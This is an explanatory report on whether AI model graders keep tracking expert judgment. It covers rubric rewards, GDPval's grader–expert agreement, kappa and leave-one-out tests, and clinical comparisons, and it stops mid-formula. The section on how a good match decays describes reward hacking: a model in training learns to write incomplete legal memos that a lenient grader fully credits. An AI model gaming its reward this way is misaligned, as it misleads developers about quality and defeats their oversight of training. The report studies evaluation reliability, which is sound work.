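# Leading indicators of whether model graders keep tracking expert judgment

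## What model graders do and why their match with experts can change

A model grader is an AI model that scores or compares the work of other AI models. Researchers also call it an LLM judge, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone writes a prompt that contains the task, the answer and a standard of quality, and the grader returns a number, a pass or fail, or a preference for one answer over another. Developers use model graders because qualified people are scarce and slow. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for dental hygiene students and judged that teachers of the subject could rarely review text at the scale that training requires.

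The grades are useful only while they match expert judgment, meaning the judgment of people qualified in the relevant field. That match can go from good to poor from one year to the next, even if nobody changes the grader.

### Scoring and training

Model graders do much of the scoring on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. They often work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's sense of a good essay into points another teacher could check.

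The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average reward become more likely. A model grader that supplies this number is the training grader. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores as the reward for questions in medicine and science, where no program could simply mark the answer right or wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation:

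$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks a fault, and an answer earns $|w_k|$ points by avoiding it. Suppose a model has to write a legal memo on whether a tenant may withhold rent. The rubric gives 5 points for stating what notice the tenant must give, 3 for citing the governing statute, and −2 for inventing a court case. A memo that explains the notice, omits the statute and invents nothing earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of 10, a reward of 0.7. The training algorithm receives only the 0.7, so if the grader misreads the memo, the model is trained on that mistake.

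Experts do not grade the answers themselves because training produces too many of them. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, training went through 12,519 prompts five times. A physician who spent six minutes grading one answer per prompt on each pass would need more than 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, and the method requires several answers per prompt.

Some graders compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Many such wins and losses yield an Elo rating, a score that comes from chess, in which the difference $D$ between two models implies an expected win rate:

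$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings are equally likely to win a comparison. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction until its rating was 181 points above the original's. It won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, as the formula implies. People can also make the comparisons. A preference arena is a public site where users vote for whichever of two anonymous model answers they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking.

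Anonymity matters for experts too, because a reviewer who does not know who or what produced the work cannot be swayed directly by a model's reputation or a dislike of machines. This is hard to guarantee in practice. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked unlabeled work, but the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Work that a program can check, and work that it cannot

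Many tasks need no model grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes automatic checks as a natural fit for software, since code either runs and passes its tests or does not. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported problem from a real Python project and then runs the project's test suite. A fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Whether a test passes is not a matter of opinion, but these checks can miss problems. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 forum post, points out that the evaluation group METR found many fixes that pass SWE-bench would not be accepted into the real project.

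A legal memo has no test suite, so someone has to judge whether it found the issue that matters and whether the client could act on it, and two good lawyers may disagree. Anthropic similarly says that the quality of research "can only be judged relative to the task", because a market scan and a scientific report call for different kinds of thoroughness. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* still proposes more tests of this kind, such as whether an AI system can publish a law review article, on the grounds that they would be messier but in many ways more informative. One existing example in law is *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law that uses a model grader and checks it against blind human reviewers.

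The distinction matters for training because a model can learn only from differences that affect the reward. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check correlates tightly with quality, and the check can rank solutions by degree. A model grader with a rubric provides the speed, scale and ranking with little effort, but it cannot make lawyers agree on what makes a good memo. For work of this kind, a tight correlation with quality is the same thing as a close match with expert judgment.

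That match limits how far training can improve the model. Training can improve legal memos as long as the grader prefers the memo that a lawyer would prefer. Past that point, the reward is noise or, worse, pushes the model toward something lawyers don't want. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where, beyond math and coding, answers to hard problems can be graded automatically, and how far progress in those areas will spill over into others. Unless the spillover is large, reinforcement learning will keep working roughly only in fields that have a trustworthy grader.

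### Two expectations

Graders might be expected to improve along with the models they grade. Motwani and colleagues found that a model can write several stories and pick one that is better than what it writes on a single try, and that a bigger model gained more from doing this. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), more capable graders also tended to agree more with human reviewers, though the run covered only 20 papers.

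Others instead expect graders to fall behind the work they grade, and training on such tasks to stall. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* contrasts rapid gains in math and code with limited progress where verification is weak or delayed, as in research planning. Chen and colleagues likewise write that evaluation and supervision methods consistently trail the models.

Neither expectation has much evidence behind it yet. Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the reference for story quality, so their test shows small models tracking a larger one and is little evidence about whether they track experts. Slow progress on research planning may have causes other than bad grading, such as attempts too poor for a grader to tell apart. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing an AI safety experiment and marked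 each attempt against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker could hardly have told better from worse, and the task would have looked ungradable. Later models produced partial solutions, and the same requirements did distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

The two expectations also conflict less than they seem to. A grader can improve every year and still match experts less closely if the difficulty of grading the work grows faster than the grader's skill.

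### How a good match decays

A model grader's match with experts can change in three ways: outputs become harder to tell apart, training optimizes outputs to score well with the grader, or the grader shares blind spots with the model it grades.

The Elo formula predicts less consistent verdicts when two outputs are similar in quality. A lead of 181 points means winning about 74% of the time, but a lead of 20 points means winning only about 53% of the time. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same curve as Elo on a different scale, and show this effect in model graders. They asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict 96% of the time on the quarter of pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, and 66% of the time on the closest quarter.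 People also disagree most on close pairs, so the fair standard for a grader is expert–expert agreement, the rate at which two experts match each other on the same work.

Brocai and Becker see little harm in this if the aim is to rank many texts, because errors on near-ties hardly move the ranking. That holds for school essays of widely varying quality. It is less reassuring for frontier outputs, meaning those of the strongest current models, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards of near-equal systems. Training is harder still, because the algorithm compares answers by one model to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a pilot of that situation, with four answers per prompt from a single model and a stronger model as the reference. Across all answers, the grader's scores correlated with the reference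 at 0.70. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.29 and 69.4% of the grader's judgments were ties. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the numbers are rough, but a grader with a respectable overall correlation clearly can be nearly useless for picking the better of two similar answers.

Optimization against the grader works differently, and it can ruin a match that was excellent at the start. Suppose the grader of rent memos gives full marks for "states the notice period and how to serve it" when a memo contains only the notice period. This error may be rare among ordinary memos and hardly affect measured agreement with lawyers. But during training, a memo with half the content earns the same reward as a complete one and is easier to write, so the model produces more of them with every step and the error becomes common. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward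 rises but the quality it stands for does not. Mahmoud and colleagues found that giving credit for part of a compound criterion was one of the recurring errors.

Agreement measured on a model's outputs before training is weak evidence of agreement afterwards, because training pushes the model toward the cases where grader and expert disagree. Even a grader that applies its rubric perfectly can stop matching experts if the rubric leaves something out. The rent rubric above, for example, doesn't penalize a memo for being forty pages long.

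Errors that a grader shares with the model it grades are the hardest cause to detect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one strong model's answers as the key for grading other models. The strong model inflated the scores of weaker models because an answer passed whenever both models had made the same mistake, and the inflation was worst for models from the same company. It also marked down models more accurate than itself, which is a problem when grading frontier outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar risk in medicine, where a GPT-based grader may give high scores to GPT-written text that contains errors because models of that family systematically fail to recognize those errors.

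Choosing a grader from another company gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM graders with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities over fixed answers. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM graders' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On criteria with graded scales, the graders also agreed with one another more than with the human raters, although noisy human labels or a shared tendency to mark strictly could also explain this. Whatever the cause, agreement among graders is weak evidence that any of them is right, which is why DeShong and colleagues reserve the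 last stage of their screening procedure for human experts.

### Noticing early

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest becomes visible. Tire tread, for example, wears down for months before the car first slides on a wet road, so a driver who checks it has time to act. An accident report is also accurate, but it comes too late. For model graders, the equivalent of an accident report would be a law firm finding that highly graded memos lose cases, or a developer finding that a year of training raised scores without improving the work.

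An indicator also needs to be repeatable, hard to game and inexpensive. It should apply the same procedure to fresh outputs from each new generation of models, since a result about last year's models may no longer hold. Some expert verdicts have to stay private, because a developer can raise a grader's score on a known set by tuning the grader to that set, without making it match experts better elsewhere. The indicator should need little expert time, because one that takes a thousand hours from specialists is unlikely to be run more than once.

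Three imperfect but useful measurements can indicate whether model graders still track expert judgment. The first is grader–expert agreement, which is how often, or how closely, a model grader's verdicts match those of blinded experts on the same work, compared with how well the experts match each other. The second is the gap between results from preference arenas and from expert-graded occupational evaluations, in which people in a profession judge work on real tasks from that profession. This gap indicates whether the answers the public prefers are still ones professionals would accept. The third is whether a model's gains against its training grader hold up when experts, or a reference panel of stronger graders not used in training, judge its work.

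## Measuring agreement between a grader and blinded experts

Calculating grader–expert agreement takes minutes. Most of the work, and most of the mistakes that can make the result misleading, come before that.

OpenAI's GDPval is a good case to follow because Patwardhan and colleagues describe every step of it, including the parts that went badly.

### Choosing tasks and outputs

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers, film editors and concierges.

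Professionals wrote the tasks from work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the finished product the professional delivered. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a printable manual for handling reservations. The average public task takes a professional close to seven hours, and at least three people reviewed each one before it entered the set.

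An agreement figure holds only for the kind of work in the sample. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on private data, specialized company software or conversations with colleagues, and experts rated 89% of its requests as well specified. Work done from a precise request is easier to grade because part of it can be checked against the request, such as whether a manual has the sections the client wanted. Experts would probably disagree more about work done from a vague request, and a grader that does well on GDPval may not do well on that work.

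Measured agreement depends as much on which outputs are graded as on which tasks are chosen. Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, because their work was easy to tell from a professional's. The average over all seven therefore overstates agreement on frontier outputs. A team that wants an early warning should report agreement separately for each model and watch the figure for the strongest ones.

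### Finding experts and keeping them blind

OpenAI required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average expert had 14. Candidates also went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Experts graded work from their own occupation, so lawyers judged legal memos and nurses judged nursing documents.

Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. The grader ranked the deliverables and wrote down the reasons. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames, but some deliverables still contained clues about which model had written them. Grok sometimes named itself, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude tended to write in the first person. OpenAI left these clues in because editing the text would have changed the work under review.

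When experts can tell which deliverable a machine made, the effect on measured agreement is hard to predict. If most experts dislike work that looks machine-made, they will agree with one another more often, for a reason that has little to do with quality. A grader that OpenAI trained to imitate experts could pick up the same dislike and look better than it is. If some experts are prejudiced against AI and others are impressed by it, agreement falls instead. A team can easily check for the problem by asking each expert, after the verdict, which deliverable a machine made. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding held. If they are much better, the team can at least compare the verdicts of the experts who guessed correctly with those of the others.

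### Collecting several verdicts

If only one expert judges each item and disagrees with the grader, either may be wrong. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across the 220 public tasks.

Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given task. If every comparison took that long, evaluating a single model would take about 3,600 hours of expert time. The true total is lower because experts are faster when they grade the same task again, but it is still far too much for an indicator that has to be rerun for every new generation of models. Grading one output for each of 100 tasks, with three experts per output, would take at most about 550 hours.

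The repeated verdicts were useful. Patwardhan and colleagues later showed other experts a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the professional, and in 23% of these new ratings the expert preferred GPT-5's version. If each item had only the first expert's verdict, a grader that agreed with the second expert in these cases would have been marked wrong.

### Running the grader

OpenAI built its grader on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. In the version of their paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the relevant occupation reviewed them. The team then used a model to refine the wording, and an expert checked every revision.

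As far as the paper describes, the experts' instructions included no such rubric, so the grader had some expert help that the experts did not have.

OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them. Some required internet access, three involved software in languages other than Python, and others needed fonts the grader lacked or included sounds other than speech, which it could not process. Twelve tasks are too few to change the overall figure much, but the grader would probably have done badly on them, so a team should always report how many it dropped. The number of dropped tasks may also grow as models take on more work with audio and video. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks, leaves out 19 of them because they are multimodal.

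### Computing agreement

Each verdict becomes a number: 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Write $H$ for an expert's verdict and $A$ for the grader's. Agreement on one piece of work $s$ is

$$A_s^{\mathrm{HA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H - A|\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the verdicts available for that piece. Identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win or a loss scores 0.5. Expert–expert agreement uses the same formula with two experts' verdicts, $H_1$ and $H_2$. The final figures are averages over all pieces of work.

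Here are five invented comparisons, each with two experts:

| Comparison | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Grader | Grader–expert | Expert–expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In the third comparison, the grader is half a point from Expert 1 and matches Expert 2, so it scores the average of 0.5 and 1. In the fifth, the experts contradict each other and the grader calls a tie, which earns half credit with both. Overall, the grader scores 65% and the experts score 70%.

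OpenAI's grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time over three runs on the dataset, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's agreement rate as only 5% below that of the experts.

That description is a little generous, because a grader that chose between the two deliverables by coin flip would average 50% on this formula. It would match half of the clear verdicts and get half credit on every tie. The experts scored 20.8 points above that baseline and the grader scored 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much.

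The average also doesn't show that the grader matched experts less well on the work of strong OpenAI models. The general difficulty of grading strong work can't fully explain this, because the grader came closest to expert–expert agreement on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in the test. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own responses, and this grader, built on GPT-5, was judging GPT-5 and closely related models.

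An outside run is consistent with this. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, produced GDPval answers with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and submitted them to Patwardhan and colleagues' public grader. The grader gave them an average score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. OpenAI's leaderboard reported 31.9% wins for the model, or 34.6% if ties count as wins. The two setups gave the model somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. But a 13-point gap in favor of an OpenAI model is what one would expect from a grader biased toward its own model family. An agreement rate can't reveal such a bias, because the formula treats errors in both directions alike. A team should therefore also report the average of $A - H$, which is positive when the grader scores the models too high.

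The ICLR version of the paper repeats both agreement figures. The poster by Patwardhan and colleagues still calls the grader experimental, although by then the best model was winning or tying about 74% of comparisons with professionals. The 65.7% therefore measures how well a 2025 grader judged 2025 models, and is little evidence of how well it would judge later ones.

### Percent agreement, kappa or rank correlation

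GDPval's formula is a form of percent agreement, which is easy to understand but hard to compare across model generations. Suppose a weak model beats the professional in one comparison out of eight. Two raters who ignore the work and randomly pick the professional seven times out of eight will agree 78% of the time. Once the model wins half the comparisons, two raters who pick each side half the time at random will agree only 50% of the time. Raw agreement can therefore fall by 28 points as models improve, even if raters judge as carefully as before.

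Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall mix of verdicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If an expert and a grader each pass 90 of 100 rent memos, with both passing the same 82 and both failing the same 2, they agree on 84%. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If they instead each pass 50 memos, agreeing on 42 passes and 42 fails, they still agree on 84%, but chance would give only 50%, so kappa is 0.68. In the first case the grader is close to useless for finding bad memos because it fails only 2 of the 10 that the expert fails, yet raw agreement is the same in both cases.

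Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated raters choosing among four labels. Kappa between raters was about 0.8 when each rater gave a random label 10% of the time, and about 0.2 when each did so half of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues decided against kappa because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss, and plain kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. That objection is fair, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, works with ordered scales, more than two raters and missing verdicts. Either would have suited GDPval and made its figures easier to compare with those for later models.

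The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *RECITE* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise eligibility criteria to fit new evidence, had ten experts check a GPT-4o grader. On a scale from 0 to 4, weighted kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 that the experts reached with each other. With the same ratings as yes or no, kappa was 0.29. The benchmark reasonably uses the 0–4 scale as its main measure, because a yes or no discards partial agreement. The yes/no figure was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Still, anyone who has both numbers will be tempted to prefer the higher one, so it's better to choose the measure before the verdicts come in.

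Rank correlation is the usual choice when the grader's job is to order things. Spearman's version ranks the items once by the expert's scores and once by the grader's. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, it is

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores any constant bias. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a model grader was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with theirs. If the leniency is the same for every model, it does no harm to a leaderboard. It does matter for a claim that models have reached a professional standard, since an extra six points can carry a model over the line.

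Training also depends on how the grader ranks answers, but only answers to the same prompt, and a grader with a good overall correlation can still rank those badly. To check whether a training grader still works, a team should compute its correlation with expert scores separately for each prompt and then average the results. A correlation pooled across all answers mostly measures whether the grader can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

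### Pairwise comparison or rubric

GDPval's experts compared whole pieces of work, so they could reward anything they cared about, including layout and tone. The method also has no maximum score, because OpenAI can replace the professional's version with a stronger one when models overtake it. But comparing whole pieces of work leaves experts a lot of room to disagree, as the 70.8% agreement rate suggests.

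Rubrics produce much higher agreement. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's agreement formula to individual pass-or-fail criteria. Experts checked one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. They agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, and the model grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Near-unanimity is to be expected because the criteria are factual, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance or a required field is present.

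The *MKA* results don't show that its grader is far better than OpenAI's. Experts disagreed with each other on about 0.2% of criteria and with the grader on 3.8%, roughly nineteen times as often. More importantly, whoever wrote the rubric made the hard judgments and may have left out something that experts care about. High agreement on criteria indicates that the grader can apply a rubric. To find out whether the rubric measures quality, a team needs some blinded expert verdicts on whole deliverables, to check whether experts prefer the ones with higher rubric scores.

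Results reported under the GDPval name now mix these methods. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* reports a rubric score for 201 of the public tasks instead of a rate of wins and ties. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored the work from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's version, and a 4 counted as success. The paper calls this at best a proxy for expert preferences. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists another version, GDPval-AA. OpenAI's 65.7% is not evidence about any of these versions, because each uses a different grader, a different question, or both.

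### One expert or the majority

When several experts judge each item, a team can compare the grader to each expert in turn or to the majority verdict. Using the majority verdict reduces the effect of individual experts' mistakes, but it also makes unfair comparisons very easy.

Suppose three lawyers each pick the better of two memos 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time. A grader that is exactly as accurate as one of these lawyers, and whose mistakes are also independent, matches the majority 74% of the time. Comparing this figure with the 68% would wrongly suggest that the grader outperforms the lawyers.

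The opposite mistake is to measure how often a lawyer matches a majority that includes the lawyer's own vote. That figure is 84%, which makes the same grader look much worse than the lawyers. For a fair comparison, the team removes one lawyer from the panel, then measures both that lawyer and the grader against the remaining lawyers.

### Deciding whether a grader may replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out idea into a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test. It requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For each rater $j$ and item $i$, the team computes how well the grader $f$ matches the other raters:

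$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{|H_i| - 1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

Here $h_k(x_i)$ is rater $k$'s verdict on the item and $|H_i|$ is the number of raters who judged it, so $S$ is the share of the other raters who gave the same verdict as the grader. The team computes the same score for the rater who was left out. For numerical scores, the team uses the size of the error instead of exact matches.

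Then it counts. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which rater $j$ does at least as well as the grader. Items on which they tie count toward both. The null hypothesis, which the grader has to defeat, is

$$\rho_j^f \leq \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test is run for each rater to determine whether to reject the null hypothesis, with a correction for multiple tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

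Suppose we leave out one lawyer and use 100 memos. The grader matches the other lawyers better than this lawyer does on 16 memos, worse on 22, and equally well on 62. So $\rho^f$ is 0.78 and $\rho^h$ is 0.84. The test statistic is the lawyer's lead of 0.06 minus 0.2, divided by a standard error of about 0.062. This gives −2.3 and a p-value near 0.013, so the grader wins against this lawyer.

The grader passed even though it was worse than the lawyer, because the allowance covered the difference. With an allowance of 0.1, the same verdicts give a statistic of −0.65 and the grader fails. Calderon and colleagues found this sensitivity to be general. Models failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. A pass therefore means that the grader's shortfall is smaller than what someone was prepared to accept for the savings.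 That is a sensible test, as long as the team chooses the allowance beforehand and publishes it.

In MT-Bench, the task closest to GDPval, three experts chose the better of two conversations with a chatbot, and agreed with one another 66% of the time. None of the six then-current models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed the test, even with the larger allowance. GPT-4o failed although it matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. Comparing that 68% with the experts' 66% is the unfair comparison from the previous section, and the leave-one-out test shows no advantage for GPT-4o.

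The test can also pass a grader for a bad reason. On a dataset of article summaries, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. A small open model, Mistral-v3, passed on this aspect while stronger models did not, mainly because it also gave almost everything the top score. A grader that gave the top score every time would have done about as well. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare verdicts in such cases. The same problem is likely with frontier outputs, since most of them may be good and the grader is useful for catching the few that aren't.

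When only one expert is available, the team can recruit less qualified people and test whether the grader matches the expert better than they do. A law firm could compare the judgments of the grader and three law students with those of one senior partner. The result depends on how skilled the students are, because weak students would make the grader look good.

A practical obstacle is that the test needs the same raters on every item. GDPval can't meet this, since no one is qualified to judge both nursing documents and engineering drawings. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement. Their method draws three human verdicts for each item, swaps one of them for the grader's verdict, and compares the agreement within the mixed panel, $R_m$, with the agreement within the all-human panel, $R_h$. It repeats this hundreds of times on resampled items. With panels of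 three, the grader passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

If human agreement is 0.4 on Krippendorff's alpha, the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.34. The allowance grows with human disagreement, so nobody has to pick a value for each type of rater. About 100 items were usually enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each. The dataset mattered more than anything else. On a dataset about persuasion, none of the models passed, and replacing one human rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. There is no industry-wide answer to whether models can replace human raters, and a pass in one field is a poor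 reason to skip the test in another.

The allowance grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations a grader that answered at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold. If experts find the work of two frontier models nearly interchangeable, their agreement may drop into the range where a pass is uninformative, possibly just when the graders most need checking.

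### Is expert–expert agreement a ceiling?

A grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, so expert–expert agreement is not the upper limit that papers often present it as.

The lawyers in the earlier example are right 80% of the time and agree with one another 68% of the time. A grader that always picked the better memo would match each of them 80% of the time. The lawyers' agreement with one another is lower because it is reduced by two people's mistakes, while the perfect grader's score is reduced by only one person's. Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their measure, the best possible grader always gives the majority verdict when verdicts are categories and the average when they are numerical scores, and it does at least as well as every individual rater on every item.

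The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how accurate GDPval's grader is, if we assume that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that experts make independent mistakes at the same rate. Two experts who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this equal to the experts' 70.8% agreement rate gives a $p$ of about 0.82, so a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. To reach its actual 65.7%, OpenAI's grader would have to be right about 74% of the time. Under these assumptions, the grader picks the wrong deliverable 26% of the time and an expert 18% of the time, a larger gap than the 5-point difference in agreement rates. The assumptions are crude, in particular because experts who share a taste for neat formatting will agree more often than their accuracy warrants.

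Graders exceed the supposed ceiling in practice. In 49 of the 71 cases in which a model passed Omar and colleagues' test, the panel that included the model had higher agreement than the all-human panel. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three people graded the same answers and all agreed in only 3 of 20 cases, but the automated grader still closely tracked their combined judgment.

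Whether this makes the grader better than an expert depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree because of slips, such as missing a clause or reading while tired, then the majority is closer to the truth and a grader that predicts it is doing well. Omar and colleagues provide some support for this view with a set of photographs that had established labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But this may not hold for tasks like judging a legal strategy, which is very different from identifying what is in a photograph.

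Two good lawyers may also disagree because one would settle and the other would litigate. Neither has made a mistake that averaging could remove, and a grader that always sides with the majority ignores a legitimate opinion. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test for such cases, in which a grader also fails if it makes the panel much more uniform.

The majority of experts can also be wrong. Experts and graders may both be too impressed by confident prose, and a test that relies only on human verdicts can't detect a bias that the humans share. As models improve, more of their errors may be ones that a professional misses in an hour's reading. A grader could then agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other by missing the same errors.

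So expert–expert agreement is best treated as the score a grader would get if it were about as good as one typical expert. A grader well below it, like OpenAI's, has clear room to improve. When a grader is above it, agreement figures alone can't show whether the grader is better than the experts or shares their blind spots. GDPval's experts explained every ranking, so a team could investigate this by showing a second panel those explanations alongside the grader's and asking which ones identify real features of the work.

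## What agreement studies on recent models have found

Since GDPval reported 65.7% agreement, several 2026 studies have compared newer graders with people on newer work. The lowest result was a ranking that matched the experts' less often than a random ranking would, and the highest was a kappa of 0.94. Most of this range comes from differences between the tasks. Graders did well when they could check the work against a known answer or a detailed checklist, and much worse when they had to decide which of two good answers was better.

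### Physicians and graders on the same clinical answers

US physicians ask OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for clinical use, more than a million questions a day. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 of these questions from one week in June 2026, lightly reworded them, and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes.

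Then 149 practicing physicians made 1,156 pairwise comparisons of the answers, each on questions from their own specialty. The survey showed the two answers in random order, with identical formatting and without the systems' names. The physicians rated each pair for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". About two thirds saw plain text only, because citations can reveal which system wrote an answer.

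The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five dimensions, and GPT-5.5 came last on all five. The study measured preference by win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. For accuracy, the win difference was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models grade the same pairs, with the same five questions and no names. The graders mostly put OpenEvidence first as well, but they often got the rest of the order wrong. The measure here is Kendall's tau, which checks for every pair of systems whether the grader and the physicians put them in the same order. Four systems make six pairs, so if $C$ pairs match and $D$ do not,

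$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

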